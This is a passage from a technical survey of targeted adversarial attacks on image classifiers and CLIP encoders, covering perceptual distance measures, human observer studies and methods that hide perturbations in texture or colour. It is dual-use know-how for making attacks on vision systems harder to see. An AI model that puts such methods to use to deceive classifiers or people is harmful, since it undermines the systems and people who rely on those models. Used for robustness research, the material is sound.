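In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) measured how much this matters for CLIP-type encoders rather than ordinary classifiers. These encoders turn images and text into vectors, with similar vectors for a matching image and caption. The attack's loss raises the image's similarity to the target's name and lowers its similarity to the source's name. Yang and Zhou ran the same attack on each encoder for 20 steps of Adam, then classified the resulting images with an ordinary ResNet-50 that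 was not used in the attack.

The score is the rise in the target's logit on ResNet-50, relative to the other classes. From this they subtract the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes, so that a general disturbance of the logits does not count. For comparison, blending a photograph half and half with a real photograph of the target gave a score of about 5.4. Each figure below is an average over 300 pairs of image and target:

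| Encoder | Budget 4 | Budget 16 | Budget 64 | Similarity to target on the attacked encoder, budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| FARE, hardened | 0.31 | 2.44 | 3.40 | 0.38 |
| TeCoA, hardened | 0.29 | 3.16 | 5.24 | 0.32 |

Ordinary CLIP scored its own attacked images as the closest to the target, but ResNet-50 rarely recognized the target in them. At a budget of 64, the target was among ResNet-50's top five classes for 1.3% of the images from ordinary CLIP and 29.3% of those from TeCoA. Two other hardened encoders behaved like FARE and TeCoA, and SigLIP, an ordinary encoder with a different design, behaved like CLIP.

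The perturbation budget mattered almost as much as the encoder. At a budget of 4, every score was close to zero. Even at 64, four times the usual limit for transfer attacks, no encoder's average reached the reference score from the half-and-half blend. TeCoA and one of the two additional hardened encoders came close, and their averages were above a second estimate of the reference, 4.65.

Changing the attack had a smaller effect than changing the encoder. In an exploratory test at a budget of 64, the original attack scored 0.75 on ordinary CLIP and 5.02 on TeCoA, a 100-step projected gradient attack scored 0.61 and 4.59, and a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack scored 0.50 and 3.02. The attacks differ in their optimisers and numbers of steps as well as their losses, so the test does not isolate the effect of the loss. The results suggest that the choice of attack matters more when the network's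 gradients are object-like.

On a hardened encoder, images whose similarity to the target rose most also tended to gain most on ResNet-50, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. On ordinary CLIP, the correlation was practically zero, so a lower loss on an ordinary encoder did not indicate a more target-like image. The same may hold for ordinary classifiers, but Yang and Zhou did not test attacks on them. They also used published encoders that differ in more than their hardening, and they measured what a classifier recognises, which may differ from what people see.

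### Drawing the target into the scene

Target-like structure can also come from outside the loss. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) add a second, less prominent object to the scene, which they call a carrier. They attack an ordinary classifier, ResNet-50. The image generator FLUX draws the carrier in plain view and then redraws the whole image while the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy steers the result, so the change is not a small perturbation of a photograph.

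The loss was the same throughout, and only the carrier changed. With 20 subjects and 30 targets, and with the carrier placed in the scene by compositing, the target appeared among the top five classes of other classifiers at these average rates:

| Carrier | Rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A different object that somewhat resembles the target | 7.2% |
| A different object with added features of the target | 15.2% |
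| An object of the target class | 34.2% |

The last figure needs careful interpretation, because a classifier that reports a fox when the scene contains one is correct. The rise from 2.2% to 7.2% is more informative about target-like features, but the rise was much smaller with another scene-building method, which reached only 3.0%.

The carrier also changes where the attack alters the image. At each guided step, the attack rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length, so a large gradient on the carrier leaves less of the step for the main subject. If the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 1 on the rest of the image, the subject receives 95% of the step's length. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 3 reduces this to 69%. (These percentages don't add up to 100 because the lengths combine as squares.) A signed attack would not show this effect, because it changes every colour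 value by the same amount, regardless of the gradient elsewhere.

To test how much the classifier relied on the carrier, Jiang and colleagues painted it white in 1,130 successful images and left the subject unchanged. ResNet-50 no longer output the target class in 597 of them (53%). It still did in the other 47%, so the changes outside the carrier were enough to produce the target class in those images.

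## Whether people can see the perturbation

Papers often call a perturbation imperceptible because it stays within a budget of 8 or 16. Only observers can settle whether people notice it, and their answers depend on what the researcher asks them to do:

| Question | Typical task |
|---|---|
| Can people detect the change? | Pick the altered image from a pair |
| Does the change annoy them? | Rate the damage, from "imperceptible" to "very annoying" |
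| Do they still recognise the object? | Name what the image shows |
| Does it bias them toward the target? | Choose which of two altered images looks more like the target class |

Whether people notice a perturbation, whether they still recognize the image, and whether they mind the change are separate questions. If an attack aimed at "cat" leaves a photograph of a dog slightly grainy, everyone may notice the grain and still call the animal a dog, and hardly anyone may mind. Recognition is a very lenient test of visibility. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an experiment in which 349 people identified handwritten digits, and their accuracy fell sharply only when the attack changed more than about 14% of the pixels (112 of 784), which would be hard to miss.

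### Two perturbations with the same norms

Perturbations with different spatial patterns can have the same L-infinity norm, L2 norm and peak signal-to-noise ratio. For example, every colour value in a 299 by 299 pixel image could change by either +16 or −16, with the sign alternating from pixel to pixel, like a fine checkerboard, or between square patches 50 pixels wide. Ignoring clipping, both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 16 and, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of √268,203 × 16/255, or about 32.5. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the full range of a colour value with the root-mean-square change, is 20 log₁₀(255/16), or about 24 decibels, for both.

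On a plain grey image, the patches would be obvious, but the checkerboard would look like faint grain or almost plain grey. An ordinary desktop monitor at arm's length shows roughly 40 pixels per degree of the viewer's visual field, so each row of the checkerboard has about 20 light–dark cycles per degree. The eye is far less sensitive to contrast at that frequency than at a few cycles per degree. Zooming in would make the checkerboard obvious too, without changing any of the three numbers.

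### Measures meant to match human vision

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images in small windows. For an original x and an altered version x′, each window's score is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) · (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) · (s + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

where μ and μ′ are the average values in the window, σ and σ′ the standard deviations, s the covariance between the two versions, and the three C's small constants. The factors compare brightness, contrast and structure, and identical windows score 1. SSIM takes some account of the way texture hides noise. With the usual constants, the checkerboard scores about 0.95 where the photograph already varies with a standard deviation of 50, but only 0.19 on plain grey.

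SSIM works poorly on the patches. On mid-grey, a 7 by 7 pixel window inside a patch differs from the original only by a small change in brightness, so it scores 0.99. Windows that cross an edge score much lower, but most windows don't cross one, so the average is about 0.8. SSIM therefore rates the patches as far closer to the original than the checkerboard, while a viewer at arm's length would probably say the opposite. The window has a fixed size in pixels, so SSIM doesn't account for viewing distance.

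Learned perceptual distance uses the features of a trained network instead of pixel statistics. The best-known version, LPIPS, is

d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖ w_l ⊙ (f̂_lp(x) − f̂_lp(x′)) ‖₂²

Here f̂_lp is the list of features at position p of layer l, scaled to length 1, and N_l is the number of positions in that layer. Its designers chose the weights w_l to fit human judgments of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS on pairs of original and attacked images that participants had judged to be "the same" or "different". LPIPS matched their answers best with features from AlexNet, and slightly less well with features from an ordinary ResNet-50. This dependence on the network is a weakness, because an attack designed to change a network's output can also change its features a lot while people see very little. An attacker who optimises the measure directly may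 also find visible changes that it doesn't detect.

Perceptual colour distance corrects for the fact that equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equally large. The standard formula, CIEDE2000, first converts each colour to lightness, chroma (roughly, colourfulness) and hue:

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) ]

The S terms rescale each difference according to the colour. For example, a given change in chroma counts for more near grey than in a vivid colour. R corrects an interaction that matters mostly for blues. Colour scientists fitted the formula to uniform samples seen next to each other, but attacks apply it one pixel at a time. It has no term for neighbouring pixels, so on plain grey it gives the checkerboard and the patches practically the same total.

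Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, checked eighteen measures against human ratings. They attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 observers saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). These are the correlations with the average ratings for five of the measures, leaving out minus signs:

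| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring what people see. Their evidence is strong for the L-infinity norm, but the L2 norm's ranking of the images matched people's ratings better than SSIM's did. The L2 norm has the same rank correlation as the peak signal-to-noise ratio because, for images of equal size, that ratio is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale. The study also tested a very wide range of attack strengths, and for one attack the largest budget was a thousand times the smallest. Almost any measure of the amount of change will correlate with ratings over such a range, so the correlation is weak evidence that a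 measure can separate two attacks with the same budget.

A harder test gave much lower correlations. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 346 people for attacks that recolour photographs or redraw them with an image generator. They compared 15 measures that use the original image, and even the most consistent one rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with the ratings. Its correlation was near zero for three of the six attacks. Participants usually had no original to compare with, which may explain part of the drop.

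### When people first notice a change

In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), Sen, Zhu and colleagues measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that an average observer can see. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and applied ten patterns of change to each. Eight patterns were simple, ranging from changing a single red value to shifting every value in the image. The other two came from the fast gradient sign method and a targeted projected gradient attack.

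Participants started from the original photograph and pressed a key to strengthen the pattern one step at a time, until they thought the image was just noticeably different. They could also step back to the original. In four trials, heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20, and Sen and colleagues dropped anyone who didn't respond within two steps of it. Of 68 people enrolled, 42 remained.

If a distance measure matched human vision, every pattern would become noticeable at the same distance from the original. For each photograph, Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest of these distances by the smallest, a ratio that would be 1 for a perfect measure.

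| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Deep embedding (L2 distance) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

Earth mover's distance, as used here, is the smallest total shift in colour values that turns one image's histogram into the other's, so it ignores where the pixels are. The deep embedding is the last hidden layer of Inception-v3. It differs from LPIPS but illustrates the same weakness. When people first noticed a change in the macaw image, the targeted attack had moved the embedding by 13.6, while scattered red dots had moved it by only 1.8.

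None of the measures has a ratio close to 1. The largest ratios, however, depend on including patterns that change one value out of 268,203, unlike any ordinary attack. About half the participants never noticed those patterns, and the table leaves out the trials in which they gave up.

Two patterns that change most of the image make a fairer comparison. On the macaw, people noticed the targeted attack at an L2 norm of 1,049 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is a root-mean-square change of about 2 steps. The other pattern raised every value below 128 and lowered the rest, and people noticed it only at 4,402, or about 8.5 steps. The attack's fine noise was much easier to see than the broad change, the opposite of the result with the grey checkerboard. The broad change was probably harder to see because it followed the photograph's light and shade, so the picture only looked a little faded. Knowing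 whether a pattern is fine or coarse is therefore not enough to predict its visibility.

The usual limits on perturbation size can also allow visible changes and exclude invisible ones. In the panda image, people noticed the fast gradient sign pattern at an L-infinity norm of 4, half the common limit of 8. In the cat image, they did not notice a change to a small central rectangle until its norm reached 35, although Inception-v3 had already changed its label to "lynx" at 20.

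These thresholds belong to a demanding task. Stepping an image back and forth in place makes small changes stand out, and viewers of an attacked photograph rarely have the original. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side. They performed at chance with a budget of 4 and were right 60.8% of the time with a budget of 8. (That attack protects photographs from image generators and does not target a classifier, so the patterns may differ too.)

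### Do people lean toward the target?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed attacked images to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise that cut visual processing short. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack minimized a targeted cross-entropy loss on ten networks at once, with a perturbation budget of 32, which is large enough to notice on the screen. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation vertically before adding it, which kept its norms but removed nearly all its effect on networks.

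People made more errors with the attacked images than with the control. A later analysis estimated the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66. In another condition, which used a perturbation budget of 40, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise.

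Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and lowered the budgets to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as "cat". Each of three experiments had about 390 participants:

| Pair shown | Average bias above 50% (95% interval) |
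|---|---|
| The named class is the true class: one version made more like it, one less | 3 to 5 points |
| One version perturbed toward the named class, one with the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| One version perturbed toward the named class, one toward a third class | 5 to 7 points |

The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2, where Cohen's d was between 0.18 and 0.20. In the third experiment, people chose the expected image 52% of the time at that budget, while a network not used in the attack did so 85.3% of the time. Even at a budget of 16, people made few mistakes when asked what a single image showed.

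In a separate test, people judged the attacked image more distorted than the control image with the mirrored perturbation, although the two perturbations had the same norm and texture. How a perturbation lines up with the photograph therefore affects how visible it is. Veerabadran and colleagues report that perceived distortion did not explain people's choices in the main experiment.

Choosing the expected image 52% of the time does not mean that people see the target. Participants would reach that rate if they saw something cat-like on 4% of trials and guessed on the others (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52). They could also reach it if a weak signal slightly biased every choice without anyone seeing a cat. The task can't distinguish these cases because participants must choose even when neither image looks like the named class. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision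 can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

How often people agree with a network's label also depends on the labels they can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people can anticipate how machines will label such images. In one experiment, close to 90% of participants matched the network's labels more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that a participant needed to match only 2 of 48 images to be counted in that group, and that average agreement was about 10%, against 2% by chance. They then took ten of the images, which were synthetic patterns rather than altered photographs, and offered four labels for each. With random alternatives, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time.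 Agreement fell to 28.5%, against 25% by chance, when the alternatives shared obvious features with the image, such as an orange curve that could suggest a volcano or a lighter. The higher agreement with random alternatives therefore came mostly from people ruling out labels that didn't fit.

The attacks by Veerabadran and colleagues all used cross-entropy, so their results cannot show whether another loss would bias people more. The choice of surrogate model did affect people's responses. At a budget of 16, people who were asked which image looked more like the target chose images computed on transformers over images computed on convolutional networks at rates 10 to 13 points above chance. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, but edge strength was only weakly correlated with people's choices (0.16).

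### What a fair comparison of losses would take

There appears to be no published observer study that compares cross-entropy, margin and logit losses at equal success and equal budget. The closest results compare whole attacks:

- *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports that two attacks, Bandits and NES, both succeeded 99.8% of the time at a budget of 20. Observers detected the Bandits images less often, at a rate of 54%. This matches success and budget, but both attacks work without the model's gradients and differ in how they search.
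- In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants picked the 20 most perturbed of 40 images, all with a budget of 16. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two. The attacks differ in much more than their losses.
- *SemanticAdv* (2019) compares a face-editing attack with Carlini and Wagner's at the same threshold for success. Participants saw each attacked face with its original for two seconds and chose the attacked one as more reasonable-looking in 39% of trials for the edits and 30% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The budgets were not matched.

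Whether people notice cAdv, a recolouring attack, depends heavily on the experimental setup. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people saw pairs of images for three seconds and picked the cAdv image as the realistic one 47.6% of the time, close to chance. Fazlija and colleagues let people take as long as they liked to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and cAdv images averaged −1.67. They had attacked a hardened network, which probably required larger changes to the images.

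A study comparing losses should change only the loss and keep the photographs, targets, surrogate, optimiser and input transformations the same. Matching the losses' success rates is fairly easy in white-box attacks, where several losses often reach the target on nearly every image. It is harder in transfer attacks, because the logit loss can succeed far more often than cross-entropy at the same perturbation budget. Keeping only the images on which both succeed would restrict the study to easy cases.

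A better experiment would run each loss at several budgets and plot how often people detect the change against how often the attack succeeds. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) includes a small plot of this kind for four attacks, with eight observers. Comparing losses at equal budget and at equal success could give opposite answers. For example, the logit loss might produce a more visible pattern than cross-entropy when both use a budget of 16, but a less visible one if it needs a budget of only 10 to match cross-entropy's success at 16.

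The study needs a mirrored version of each perturbation and random noise with the same L2 norm, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the amount of change. The protocol in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes such noise and never shows a participant the same photograph at two strengths. Some image pairs should be identical, because people sometimes report differences that aren't there, as participants did for 4.1% of identical pairs in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Everyone should see the images at the same size and distance, with no rescaling.

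A study needs about 1,500 independent judgments per loss to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 65%. In practice it needs more, because judgments by the same person or of the same photograph tend to be alike. Fazlija and colleagues collect 2,500 judgments of attacked images from 50 people, at about £215 per attack, and fit a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and images.

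They also warn that failing to find a difference between two sets of images doesn't prove the sets look the same. They instead use an equivalence test, setting a tolerance in advance and checking whether the data rule out any larger difference. With a tolerance of 0.2 points on their scale, none of the six attacks they tested produced images that passed as equivalent to real photographs.

Detecting the perturbation would not show whether one loss makes the target class more visible. To test this, a separate group should first say what they see in the attacked images without a list of labels, then choose among labels that share the image's obvious colours and shapes. If people name the target more often under the logit loss than under cross-entropy, and the mirrored perturbations show no such difference, the logit loss has made the target easier to see.

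## Adding a visibility penalty to the objective

An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation puts a cost on every change, but it measures that cost with a pixel norm, which is a poor guide to what people see. Several methods replace or supplement the norm with a measure meant to follow human vision. The attacker then minimises

V(x, x′) + λ · L(x′, t)

where x′ is the altered image, V is the estimated visibility of the change and L is the loss for reaching the target class t. The constant λ plays the same role as c in Carlini and Wagner's formulation. Some methods pursue the same two goals without adding them up.

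| Method | What it tries to limit | Tested with a chosen target | Tested with observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual colour attacks | Colour difference | Yes, except for high confidence and transfer | No |
| Entropy-based attack | Changes in plain regions | Yes | Yes |
| Low-frequency constraint | Coarse changes | No | No |
| Minimum noticeable difference | Changes in pixel values, structure and edges | Yes | Yes, on a few images |
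| DASH | Loss of structural similarity | No | No |

### Why a larger change can be harder to see

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, take a flat patch of vivid green (red 15, green 240, blue 15) and add random noise of up to 15 steps to either its green values or its blue values. The noise is identical in both cases, so its norms are the same, but it is visible only when added to the green values.

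On a standard display, raising the green value of this patch by 15 brightens it by about 15%, while raising the blue value by 15 brightens it by about 0.1%. The CIEDE2000 colour differences are roughly 3 and 0.5, respectively.

Suppose an attacker has to raise the logit margin by 6 on such a patch. One unit of change adds 2 to the margin in green and 1 in blue, and costs 3 in colour difference in green and 0.5 in blue. If the costs combine as a root of summed squares, the best solutions are:

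| Quantity minimised | Green change | Blue change | L2 norm | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Colour difference | 0.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Minimising colour difference cuts it by more than half but doubles the L2 norm. The attacker makes most of the change in blue, even though green has more effect on the classifier, because an equal change in blue adds much less to the colour difference.

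### Weighted and alternating colour attacks

The weighted version, PerC-C&W, keeps Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and replaces their distance term:

minimise ‖ΔE(x, x′)‖₂ + λ · max(z_r − z_t, −κ)

ΔE is the vector of CIEDE2000 differences at every pixel, and its L2 norm is the colour distance for the whole image. Each step uses the sum of two gradients, one that moves the image toward the target class and one that moves it back toward the original.

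In the patch example, closing the gap of 6 requires a colour difference of 2.8, or about 0.47 per unit of margin. The best solution is to leave the image unchanged if λ is below 0.47, and to move it just to the boundary if λ is above 0.47. This threshold differs between images, so the attacker has to search for λ each time.

The alternating version, PerC-AL, never adds the two gradients. It repeats these steps:

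1. If the classifier does not yet output the target class, move the image a fixed length in the direction that reduces targeted cross-entropy fastest.
2. If it does, move the image a fixed length in the direction that reduces the colour distance fastest.
3. Clip the values to their valid range and round them to whole colour steps.

At the end, the attacker keeps the successful image with the smallest colour distance. On the green patch, a classification step would change green twice as much as blue, and a colour step would then reduce mainly the change in green. After many alternating steps, most of the remaining change would be in blue.

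This method has no λ, but the attacker still has to choose the step lengths. Zhao and colleagues reduce the classification step from 1 to 0.01 and the colour step from 0.5 to 0.05 during the attack. As with signed steps, a shrinking cross-entropy gradient doesn't shorten the steps.

They attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 photographs and chosen targets. Every attack below succeeded on every image:

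| Attack | Steps | L2 norm | L-infinity norm (0 to 255) | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated signed attack | Varies | 2.51 | 1.59 | 318 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114 |
| Weighted colour attack | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 68 |
| Alternating colour attack | 100 | 1.30 | 11.98 | 69 |
| Alternating colour attack | 1,000 | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57 |

The signed attack has by far the smallest L-infinity norm and by far the largest colour distance, because it makes small changes almost everywhere. The alternating attack matched the weighted attack's 9,000-step result in only 100 steps. With 300 steps each, the weighted attack had a colour distance of 150, barely below the Carlini–Wagner attack's 160.

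The colour attacks halve the colour distance, which is the quantity they minimise, but it isn't clear that people would notice the reduction. Dividing the distance by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a root-mean-square difference per pixel of 0.38 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.19 for the longer alternating attack. People usually need a difference of about 1 to tell two uniform colours apart. Both perturbations may therefore be invisible over most of the image, though some pixels change far more than the average.

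Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be small when the perturbation is small. They expect it to matter more when the attacker wants a confident misclassification. In an untargeted test that required a logit lead of 40, the colour distance was 242 (0.81 per pixel) for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 115 (0.39 per pixel) for the alternating attack.

The alternating colour attack did slightly worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack in an outside comparison. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* scores untargeted attacks by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of Inception-v3 features in two sets of images. A lower score means the sets are more alike. The alternating colour attack scored 9.58 on CIFAR-10 and 12.83 on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.23 and 11.04 for Carlini–Wagner. Its advantage in colour distance did not extend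 to FID, but FID is not a human judgement either, and these images are only 32 pixels wide.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neither ordinary nor colour-based perturbations are well hidden in smooth areas of low saturation, such as an overcast sky. They also tried multiplying the colour difference at each pixel by 1 − σ, where σ measures how much the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels vary, which reduces the penalty for changes in textured areas. Their example images show less change in the smooth regions, but they did not measure the effect.

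### Moving the change into complex regions

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, rely entirely on texture. They leave the loss alone and change the signed step:

x ← x − α · E · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The strength map E gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. To compute it, they convert the image to grey, sort the brightness values within three pixels of each location into groups, and calculate the entropy

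S = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of pixels in each group. A neighbourhood of uniform brightness has an entropy of zero. One spread evenly over eight groups has an entropy of 3 bits. They then rescale the entropies to lie between 0 and 1 and raise them to the fourth power, so a pixel with a rescaled value of 0.5 moves only a sixteenth as far per step as a pixel with a value of 1.

The map fixes in advance where the attack can make changes, so this method needs no λ. But if the map restricts the attack too much, the attack has to change the remaining pixels more. Göpfert and colleagues showed this with artificial noise maps instead of entropy. With maps of average strength 0.43, 0.14 and 0.04, the attack needed 14, 17 and 86 iterations respectively to make Inception-v3 classify an image as a slug with more than 99% confidence. The weakest map produced the most pronounced artefacts.

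Perturbations are harder to hide in images with uniform areas of colour. On a photograph of a traffic sign, the entropy-based perturbation was much less visible than the ordinary one, but on a digital drawing of the same sign, both were visible. Göpfert and colleagues judged that the entropy-based artefacts might be mistaken for those of image compression.

In a later user study, 35 participants were given 240 pairs of images made from 80 photographs. Each pair showed an original beside an identical copy, the result of an ordinary signed attack, or the result of an entropy-based attack. Participants saw each pair for five seconds, then answered "identical" or "different". Both attacks aimed to make Inception-v3 99% certain of a fixed target class. In this version, the entropy-based attack changed only pixels whose entropy exceeded a threshold.

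Participants called the entropy-based pairs identical more than half the time and the ordinary attacked pairs less than half the time, a very large difference (Cohen's d of about 2.29). However, they called the entropy-based pairs identical significantly less often than the pairs that really were identical, so the method didn't make the change invisible.

This is the most convincing test in this section, because both attacks were targeted, used the same basic procedure and aimed for the same certainty. It did not match the norms of the perturbations, but that makes the result more useful to an attacker, who cares about success and visibility rather than the norm.

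### Penalising coarse changes

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* limits the frequency of the change instead. Its penalty is

V = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁

where φ splits an image into coarse and fine parts with a wavelet transform and keeps only the coarse part. With the Haar wavelet, which the paper uses, this amounts to replacing every block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average.

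If an attack changes the four values in a block by +16, −16, −16 and +16, their average change is zero, so the penalty is zero. If it raises all four by 16, the penalty is 64.

The penalty accompanies a loss on the network's features. For a targeted attack, the paper gives

L = max(0, cos(f(x′), f(x)) − cos(f(x′), f(x_t)))

where f gives the features and x_t is a photograph of the target class. This loss reaches zero when the altered image's features are as similar to those of the target photograph as to those of the original. It does not refer to the classifier's output, so it could stop before the classifier outputs the target class. The paper tests only the untargeted version, which pushes the image toward the least similar image in its batch.

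On CIFAR-10, images made using the feature loss without the frequency penalty had an FID of 5.73, compared with 8.23 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Adding the penalty lowered the FID to 5.03, so most of the improvement came from changing the loss. The penalty barely changed the success rate, which went from 99.96% to 99.94%, but it might reduce the success of a targeted attack more.

Fine changes can be easy to see, as Sen and colleagues found with their macaw photograph, but the penalty would allow a fine checkerboard even on a clear sky.

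### Several penalties at once

Sun, Jin and Lin (2022), in *Minimum Noticeable Difference based Adversarial Privacy Preserving Image Generation*, combine three measures:

V = β₁‖x′ − x‖₁ − β₂ · SSIM(x′, x) + β₃‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₁

Here g measures edge strength at each pixel, and the β's set the weight of each part. The targeted loss is −(p_t)^r, with r = 1/16. It omits the logarithm to avoid trouble when the target's initial probability is close to zero.

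The gradient of this loss at the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by r(p_t)^r, so its direction is the same. With r = 1, the multiplier would be p_t, and an unlikely target would start with almost no gradient, the flaw that hurt the probability-based losses in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. With r = 1/16, the multiplier is 0.026 when the target's probability is one in a million and rises only to 0.0625 as the probability approaches one. The small exponent so keeps the visibility terms from outweighing the loss at the start, though it can't help if the probability has rounded to exactly zero.

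Sun and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 faces, using the least likely class or identity as the target. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels and SSIM, both of which are higher for smaller changes:

| Version | Photographs: PSNR | SSIM | Faces: PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated signed attack | 35.7 | 0.904 | 33.4 | 0.887 |
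| New loss without penalties | 44.2 | 0.954 | 32.9 | 0.789 |
| New loss with all penalties | 46.6 | 0.978 | 36.8 | 0.918 |

On the photographs, the attack achieved 8.5 decibels of its 10.9-decibel gain without any visibility penalty. That part of the gain probably came from taking small steps in proportion to the gradient instead of changing every colour value by the same amount. On the faces, the attack without penalties did worse than the signed attack, so the whole improvement came from the penalties. Sun and colleagues don't report success rates for these comparisons, and the versions may not have reached their targets equally often.

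The method also scores better on PSNR and SSIM, because its objective contains SSIM and a close relative of PSNR. Observers' ratings are a more independent check. Observers compared pairs of attacked images made from eight photographs and rated their preference from −3 to +3, where 1 meant "slightly better" and 2 "better". In the targeted test, they preferred the new method to the signed attack by 1.64 on average, and to that attack's momentum version by 2.09.

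The observers never saw the version without penalties, so these ratings support the method as a whole but not the penalties in particular. In the untargeted test, the preference over the signed attack was only 0.24, although the PSNR advantage was larger, at 13.7 decibels, so PSNR was evidently a poor guide to how strongly people would prefer one image over another.

### DASH and the price of success

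A more recent method, from Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, blends existing attacks. At each stage, it runs ten attacks on the current image and averages their results, along with the unchanged image, using learned weights. The average becomes the input to the next stage. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

1.3 · p_s + (1 − SSIM)

where p_s is the probability of the source class. This is a weighted sum, but the optimiser adjusts a few dozen blending weights rather than every pixel, and the same weights then serve for all images. All the tests are untargeted.

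Varying the number of stages shows that higher success rates come with more visible changes to the image. These results are for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained to resist attacks. The success rate is averaged over the classifier alone and with four defences that clean up the image first, such as JPEG compression. A lower LPIPS distance means the changes are less visible.

| Stages | Success, classifier alone | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
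|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 51.9% | 0.985 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.946 | 0.0115 |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |
| 5 | 100% | 99.98% | 0.929 | 0.0209 |

With one stage, the attack changes the images least but fails on more than a quarter of them. Adding a second stage raises the success rate nearly to its maximum. Going from two stages to five adds half a percentage point to the average success rate and almost doubles the LPIPS distance.

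DASH with three stages beat recent attacks designed for low visibility. One of these, AdvAD, uses a procedure adapted from diffusion image generators and averaged 79.1% success with an SSIM of 0.832 on the same classifier.

The older Carlini–Wagner attack was more competitive with DASH once Nafi and colleagues had tuned its settings. It also succeeded every time on the classifier alone, with nearly the same SSIM. DASH had a slightly better LPIPS distance (0.0139 against 0.0153), but the Carlini–Wagner attack had a clearly better FID (32.5 against 41.1). On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack also had a higher SSIM (0.978 against 0.965).

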